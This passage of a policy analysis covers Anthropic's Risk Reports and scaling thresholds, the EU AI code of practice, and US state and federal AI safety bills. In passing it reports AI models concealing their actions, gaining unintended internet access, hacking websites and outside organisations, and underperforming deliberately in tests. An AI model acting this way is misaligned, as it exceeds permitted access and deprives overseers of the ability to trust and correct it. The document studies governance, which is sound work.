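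Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide "which such arguments are adequate". If national regulators take on that role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete by lowering them.

### The Risk Reports in practice

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR, which had compared the companies' policies, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR (2026) published an original and an updated review that May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.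 The review tested the wording, because Anthropic's own officers had accepted an argument that did not satisfy an outside specialist.

In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than before. It had found that the model would misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing.

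The next full report came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic now rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests that rating on eight claims, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how they fit together. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, it reasons that:

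risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic states its estimates of these terms in words. For example, it considers broad unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing out their steps or at disguising their actions.

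Estimates given in words are hard to multiply. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and expects 30% of the harm to get past the safeguards, the product is 0.3%. Another reader of the same text might use 5% and 50% and get 2.5%, more than eight times as much. Both could call the argument strong and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic thought its claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Readers can't judge the size of this one-grade safety margin without knowing what the grades mean. Mowshowitz agreed with the final rating but doubted several of the steps behind it. He questioned why safeguards would be likely to stop broad misalignment that, by definition, everyone had failed to notice. He also pointed out that the case relies heavily on the first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert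 abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. Barrett and colleagues' method has to deal with the same problem of shared assumptions.

The argument also depends on Anthropic noticing serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objected that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

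The Next Web considered a different disclosure more serious than the new misalignment rating. Anthropic had left its blocking filters for biological weapons off for 133 million chats with contractors, from May 2025 to April 2026. This may not have broken the policy, because version 2 allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the usual standard when users were sufficiently trusted. But even a strong argument that filters are hard to defeat provides no assurance about chats that never pass through them.

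The August report also revealed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic was using internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's evidence about models' research ability had weakened as that ability approached the threshold.

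The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight", since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know that a company can suppress their work may be less candid from the start.

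### A threshold crossed by forecast

METR had much greater access for its second review, which covered the policy's most demanding threshold, on automated research. Under version 3.4, a company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year makes AI training nine times more effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective.

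In August Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company considered this more likely too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

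The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends largely on where the burden of proof lies. The policy treats the threshold as met only once Anthropic determines that it is, so if Anthropic can't tell, it can continue as before. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

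Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended filing for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. Version 3.4 allows this, with good reason, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

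The decision's requirements are less clear. The compulsory outside review applies to reports on a highly capable model, and the day before the filing Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company could therefore be past the threshold even if none of its models is. Its first promise about competitors does cover models it will "imminently develop", but only if it has a clear lead. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

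*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The policy did not clearly require this. The pause applies to release, but much of the risk in the policy's last two rows comes from models that a company uses internally.

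### The objection that readers must take it on trust

Much of the evidence for these decisions is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence, and Zinner finds that too little of the forecasting data is public for readers to assess the November decision themselves. Readers can check that Anthropic made an argument and that METR largely agreed with it, but they have to trust Anthropic and METR on whether the argument was strong.

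Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but he wants companies to make some real sacrifice before loosening a rule, since people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply. Changes to the AI research threshold support his worry to some extent. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July 2026, while its models were approaching it. In July, the company specified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

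Anthropic's answer in the policy has two parts. The first is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second is the need for flexibility. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and it found fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid". It concedes that with this flexibility, developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is.

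The case for flexibility is convincing for methods, as the company's trouble with its sixfold buffer shows, but less so for the standard itself. Anthropic could leave the choice of tests open and still state how low the risk should be and how confident its officers must be before they approve a model. The collective action argument explains why it won't promise to stop alone, but a company can publish its target without promising to wait until it meets it. The same argument is a better defence of the redactions, which Anthropic described to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

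Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since set out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive says that this work has begun and proposes including embedded evaluators in federal or other legislation on frontier AI. Such evaluators could catch a weak argument much earlier than a reviewer who receives a finished report. Under version 3.4 of the policy, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still overrule them.

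## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own officers make the final decision on whether an argument for safety is strong enough, but in the European Union a regulator can now challenge that judgement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" on the EU market. Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the company, which the Act calls the provider, to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

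These duties don't specify how much testing or protection is enough. A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 fills in much of the detail. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, is specific to models with systemic risk. Providers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code. The Commission says this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. It lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

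Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state at the start of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55. Ziosi and Anderljung, who have both written on risk thresholds, also co-wrote the chapter.

### From identifying a risk to proceeding

Before releasing a model, a signatory works through a fixed sequence:

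1. **Identify the risks.** Every provider must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could come about.
2. **Analyse them.** The provider gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the paths to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of each. The estimates can be numbers or words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.
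3. **Set acceptance criteria.** For each of the four named risks, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. **Apply a safety margin** to those criteria.
5. **Decide** whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
6. **Proceed or hold back.** The provider may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

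The code puts the burden of proof on the provider. A provider that can't determine whether a risk is acceptable may not proceed, just as if the evidence had shown the risk to be unacceptable. It must also act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

The code requires a provider to define a tier that its models have not yet reached, so once a model reaches the highest tier, the provider has to define another. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. However, the provider decides how far apart the tiers are.

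The word "measurable" applies to the tiers, not to the acceptable level of risk. A test can show that a model has reached a tier, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a given set of safeguards. The provider must explain and justify how it uses the tier to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### What the safety margin covers

The code deals with doubt about the evidence mainly through the safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of:

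- the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- the assessments, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, which someone might get round or switch off, or which the model itself might subvert.

Under-elicitation means that testers failed to draw out everything a model can do. The reference to historical accuracy is especially useful because it lets a reviewer check a margin against the provider's past errors. If a provider's last three models each proved 5 points better than its tests had shown, the provider would struggle to defend a margin of 2 points.

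The code comes closest to requiring more confidence for greater risks by calling for a margin that widens with the risk, which has much the same effect. But it sets no minimum margin or confidence level. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which doesn't help anyone choose between a margin of 2 points and one of 10.

The code's explicit scaling clause is in its recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation. It says that "the degree of scrutiny in systemic risk assessment and mitigation" should be proportionate to the risks, "in particular the level of detail in documentation and reporting". A provider with a more dangerous model should therefore examine its risks more closely and document its work in more detail, but the clause doesn't require the provider to be more certain of its conclusion or to accept less risk.

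Proportionality also allows a provider to do less when the risk is low, but under another recital, providers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with something simpler. This demanding standard applies to the choice of method rather than to the decision to release.

Under one of the code's more precise scaling rules, the more a provider's decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to break it. For example, a model's filters need only light testing if the model is too weak in biology to help an attacker, but much more if they are the main thing preventing a disaster. This matches the change in evidence that AISI expected as models improve.

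### The quality of the tests

The code requires the evaluations in a full assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is accurate within the test, for instance because the sample was large enough and the model hadn't seen the questions in training. It is externally valid if it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducible if other researchers could obtain the same result.

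External validity is probably the hardest of these to show for the newest models, which may behave differently when a task looks like a test. The code addresses part of this problem by requiring techniques that minimise deliberate underperformance and other deception during tests, but it doesn't specify how much deception can remain for a result to count.

The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the provider's scenarios. Testers also need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These rules make it harder to pass off weak testing as evidence of safety. For example, if a provider's scenario involved a well-funded terrorist group, it couldn't reasonably claim to have followed the rules after a weekend of testing by amateurs.

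### Outside evaluators and the exemption for similar models

As well as evaluating a model themselves, providers must normally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The outside evaluators can't depend on the provider financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. But the provider chooses them and still makes the decision about the model. It has to tell the regulator whether and how their findings influenced that decision.

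One of the two exceptions lets a provider go ahead without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then treat their absence as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must present no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on the relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or minor differences, and have no known feature that could materially increase the risk. The provider must also know the reference model well and leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors. If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for all its risks, the provider can also skip some of the regular six-monthly updates and needn't publish a summary of its assessment.

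This exemption saves effort on smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, where repeating everything would add little. It has two weaknesses. A model already on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The conditions also allow a provider to use each new model as the reference for the next. After ten successive models, each 2% more capable than its reference, the last would be about 22% more capable than the original reference model, even though each increase looked unimportant. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about shifting baselines applies here, although each model would still need its own risk assessment.

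### A model just below the biological tier

Suppose a provider tests its models on 200 tasks in planning biological laboratory work. It has decided that a model reaches the next tier at a score of 60%, and that any model at that tier needs much stronger filters before release. Its new model scores 57%.

Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 50% to 64%, and roughly a one-in-five chance that the model's true score is at or above the tier. Suppose also that outside experts found ways to raise the previous model's score by 5 points after its release. If the provider adopted a 5-point margin, it would treat any score above 55% as having reached the tier, and would have to strengthen its filters. With a 2-point margin, the cut-off would be 58% and the model would pass. Running 2,000 tasks would narrow the range to about 55% to 59%, but would not reveal abilities that the testers had failed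 to draw out.

The provider has to record a great deal about this decision in its framework, which describes its general approach, and in its Model Report, which covers the particular model. It also keeps much of the discretion:

| Issue | What the provider must document | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| The tier | Its definition and justification, and the safeguards planned for it | Which test to use and where to put the 60% line |
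| The score | All relevant results, how testers scored and elicited the model, and at least five random samples from each evaluation | Which techniques to use, within the rules on rigour |
| The margin | Its details, as part of a justification for why the risk is acceptable | Whether to use 2 points, 5 or some other figure |
| Later changes | Plans for developing the model over six months, and conditions that would undermine the justification | Whether the risk is likely to become unacceptable soon |
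| Outside views | Any available reports from evaluators, and the reasons for choosing them | Which evaluators to use and whether to follow their advice |

The duty to look ahead matters most when a model is this close to a tier. If the provider plans further training that could easily add 3 points, it should prepare the stronger filters now. It must also finish an updated assessment before releasing the improved version.

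*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that current requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over biological risk. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so regulators find it hard to compare companies' results. The paper recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work, and capability thresholds that each lead to a named response. In the example, a standard format would make it easier to see that one provider's 57% was equivalent to another's 65%, but it wouldn't determine which score was too dangerous.

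### The AI Office as judge

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doesn't approve them in advance. The provider must give it a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report gives the reasons for proceeding. The Office may therefore read the justification after people have started using the model.

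The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

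*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how the European Commission can test a provider's claims itself. It can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, even beyond the access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the testers did. It can also appoint independent experts. When judging their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

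This regulation also sets a standard of evidence for the regulator. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. Before imposing a fine, it must present preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has to show that the provider broke the rules, not that the model is dangerous, so in principle a poorly supported safety margin could be enough.

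The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

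New guidance has concentrated on who is responsible inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on this and offers a detailed checklist. One way to satisfy those rules is to have an executive who supports and monitors risk assessment without also running research or product development. This reduces the conflict of interest in choosing between a 2-point and a 5-point margin, though the company still makes that choice.

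### Objections from both sides

Meta has not signed the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint has some merit, because a provider can't know in advance whether the Office will find its safety margin "appropriate". But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, since Article 55 is vaguer than the code and applies anyway. According to GovAI, the Commission also draws on the code when it assesses the methods of companies that haven't signed. On the second complaint, the code does turn a general duty to assess and mitigate risk into a detailed procedure for deciding whether to proceed. Its defenders can reply that a company can hardly claim to have mitigated a risk if it releases a model without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

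Critics who want stricter oversight object that the companies still define what they are judged on. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Deciding what "safe" means, or when to stop testing, is a choice as well as a technical finding, and the paper proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. The code already requires providers to justify many of them to the Office, but the public gets at most a summary. A taxonomy would help outsiders compare companies, though a company could disclose a very lenient choice and still keep it.

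The code describes AI safety methods as an "evolving challenge" and is meant to leave room for better ones. As with Anthropic's policy, this is a better reason for flexible tests than for letting each company decide how much risk Europeans should accept. The Office could limit that discretion by issuing guidance or rejecting poor justifications.

Enforcement by the AI Office depends partly on staff and politics. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more. The Trump administration was also criticising Europe's digital rules. Researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, wanted the Office to concentrate on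 the few providers with the most capable models, and not to ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

The investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic have raised a further question about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The code's rule about proceeding applies to development and internal use, but the code requires a full assessment only before a model reaches the market and after certain later changes. Earlier in development, a provider can rely on lighter tests that needn't meet the standards of rigour, unless the results call for something more thorough. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally on evidence that would be too weak for a release. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, and the AI Office has sought expert advice on embedded evaluations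 in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic's chief executive has also backed, could examine models still in internal use.

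## Bills and laws in the United States

By late 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers of frontier AI to show that their systems are safe. The California and New York legislatures had each passed a bill barring companies from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, a ban comparable to the one in the European code of practice, but neither ban took effect. The laws enacted instead mostly require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

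### SB 1047 from draft to draft

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Early drafts exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it determined that its model had no "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause. These disasters included an attack with weapons of mass destruction and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

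The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) first called this finding a "positive safety determination". Its April text renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption", which describes the legal effect without implying that anyone has confirmed the model is safe. The developer also had to consider whether the model might come close to a hazardous capability, allowing for changes made after training and for "a reasonable margin for safety". The bill didn't specify the size of that margin.

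The developer made this determination itself, and could make it before there was a model to test, so the result would depend heavily on the margin. A developer without the exemption had to be able to shut the model down completely, and had to send an annual certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists the Division's tasks as reviewing those certifications, issuing standards and advising the Attorney General about possible violations. Developers did not need the Division's approval before releasing a model.

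LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August 2024. One of the most important changes that year was to the evidence a developer needed for the exemption. At first, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The California Legislature's marked-up draft of the bill instead requires the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model doesn't have such a capability and won't come close to one.

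Suppose a developer's tests leave a 3% chance that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would struggle to argue that it had excluded the possibility, but might well argue that it had provided reasonable assurance, a phrase financial auditors use for a high but not absolute level of assurance. Both wordings put the burden of proof on the developer and concern the strength of its evidence, but the later one allows more doubt.

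A committee of the California Assembly then proposed eliminating the exemption, adding outside audits from 2028, and creating a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the Division. Without the exemption, companies could no longer avoid most of the bill by declaring their own models harmless, but the bill also lost its clearest distinction between weak and dangerous models. Every developer above the size threshold now had to write a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

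In August, partly in response to requests from Anthropic, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". This shifted the requirement from how well the evidence supports a conclusion to how the developer behaved. The difference matters most when the best available tests can't justify much confidence, because a developer who runs them all might be as careful as anyone could be and still be unable to give reasonable assurance.

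The final bill partly closed that gap with a separate rule about the result. If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it and could use it only for purposes such as training and evaluation. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from specified kinds of event, or comparably grave harm. Even a careful developer with poor evidence would therefore have had to judge whether the remaining risk was too high to justify release.

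The August change also lightened the burden of proof for companies. To reassure developers, Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* authorised the Attorney General to sue, and in an ordinary civil case the Attorney General would have to show that a violation was more likely than not. If the evidence about a model were evenly balanced, the state would lose, whereas under the early drafts the developer couldn't have claimed the exemption.

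Under the final bill, the developer would have made the first assessment of its own model, before training and again before release. Independent auditors would have checked its compliance each year, and a court would have made the final decision if the Attorney General sued. The August amendments removed the planned Frontier Model Division but kept the Board. They also limited most financial penalties to violations that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release, but would have needed to know about the danger in time.

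A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered several factors, none of them conclusive, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of companies building similarly powerful models. That comparison could raise the standard as better methods spread, but it could also make poor practices seem reasonable if the whole industry shared them. American courts have recognised this danger since at least 1932, when Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radios, that an entire industry's usual practice may fall short of reasonable care.

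### How a reasonableness test tightens with the harm

None of SB 1047's core duties called for stronger evidence where the possible harm was greater. The word "reasonable" would have had much the same effect. Hand explained why in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In a version of his formula, a careful person takes a precaution when

C < P × L

Here C is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. As L grows, a careful person has to take more expensive precautions. Testing is a precaution, so the formula applies to evidence as well as to safeguards.

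Suppose an extra round of outside testing costs $5 million and would reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would do $500 million of damage, the testing saves an average of $50,000, and a reasonable company could skip it. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the testing saves an average of $100 million, and skipping it would be careless. The testing breaks even when the damage would be $50 billion. As models became more dangerous, the law would require more evidence even if the legislature didn't change its wording.

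Unlike most scaling clauses, a reasonableness test accounts for the cost of getting the evidence. A judgement about whether a release poses an "unreasonable" risk can also take into account the release's benefits, which scaling clauses tend to leave out. The test can also apply to dangers that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

The formula is much less useful to someone who has to decide on a release next week, because it requires a probability, and honest experts may differ by a factor of 100 or more on the probability of an unprecedented disaster. A court usually settles the question long after the accident, when knowing what went wrong may make it hard to judge how likely the accident looked beforehand.

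Liability also works less well for the largest harms. The law's standard rises with the harm, but a company's incentive to meet it stops rising once the harm exceeds what the company could pay. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so the extra testing in the example is worth at most $2 million to it. The company therefore has a financial reason to skip the testing even when the possible loss is $1 trillion.

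### The veto and what replaced it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on the cost and scale of their training. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems.

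Newsom was right that cost is a poor measure of danger, and that a fixed threshold would miss some risky models. His complaint about basic functions is less convincing. A reasonableness test would have required little of developers whose models can't do much harm, though they would still have had to pay for the protocol, the audits and the paperwork. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He asked a group of experts to advise the state, and their report helped shape the next bill.

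That bill was SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". But this wording is in the legislature's statement of findings and intent, which can help a court interpret the law but doesn't impose a duty. The legislators were describing something they hoped companies would do beyond what the law required.

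SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun to. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
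- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards.

The company must follow the framework it publishes and release a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves each company to set the acceptable probability of that harm, the minimum level of confidence, and the standard for an adequate safeguard.

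Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, a precise promise is riskier to make than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to release a model only if it is 99% confident that the risk is below its limit. If it then releases a model at 97% confidence, it has broken the law. If another developer promises to be "sufficiently confident" and releases a model at 60%, the Attorney General would have a hard time proving a violation, even though the evidence for that release is much weaker. Customers, journalists and legislators can still compare the published frameworks and see which company made the vaguer promise.

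Late amendments weakened the law further. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the main duties. They also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they cause harm, so the state may not hear about near misses. Companies don't have to publish their risk assessments for models they use only internally, but must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

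SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting a danger if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An engineer who knows only that the safety tests are too weak to reveal a danger might struggle to show that the danger is specific. The engineer would have a stronger claim if the company's framework had promised better tests, so employees also have a reason to want precise promises.

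### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The passed text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, which California was still working on. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through certain crimes committed by an AI acting largely on its own. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and write down its testing procedures.

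This was a limit on risk, and it would have been applied in the same way as SB 1047's. The developer would judge its own model before deployment, and the Attorney General could later argue in court that the developer had judged wrongly. Penalties would be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not state how probable a harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. By the logic of Hand's formula, that probability would have been lower for a model that might kill a million people than for one that might kill a hundred.

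Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban on deployment and followed California's approach, requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. They also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York went further than California by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

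The change matters most for a company that fully follows a weak policy. New York could have argued under the version that passed in June 2025 that the company's model was still too dangerous to release, but the company complies with the amended law. Ordinary negligence law still applies in both states, so people can sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, though generally only after they have been harmed. The original act would have allowed the state to intervene before any harm occurred.

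### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have introduced three bills that would have a federal agency judge frontier models, but the bills differ in how the agency would do so. Mitt Romney, a Republican, sponsored the earliest in the Senate, with four co-sponsors. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the next in September 2025. The most recent, S. 5493, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. None had become law by December 2026.

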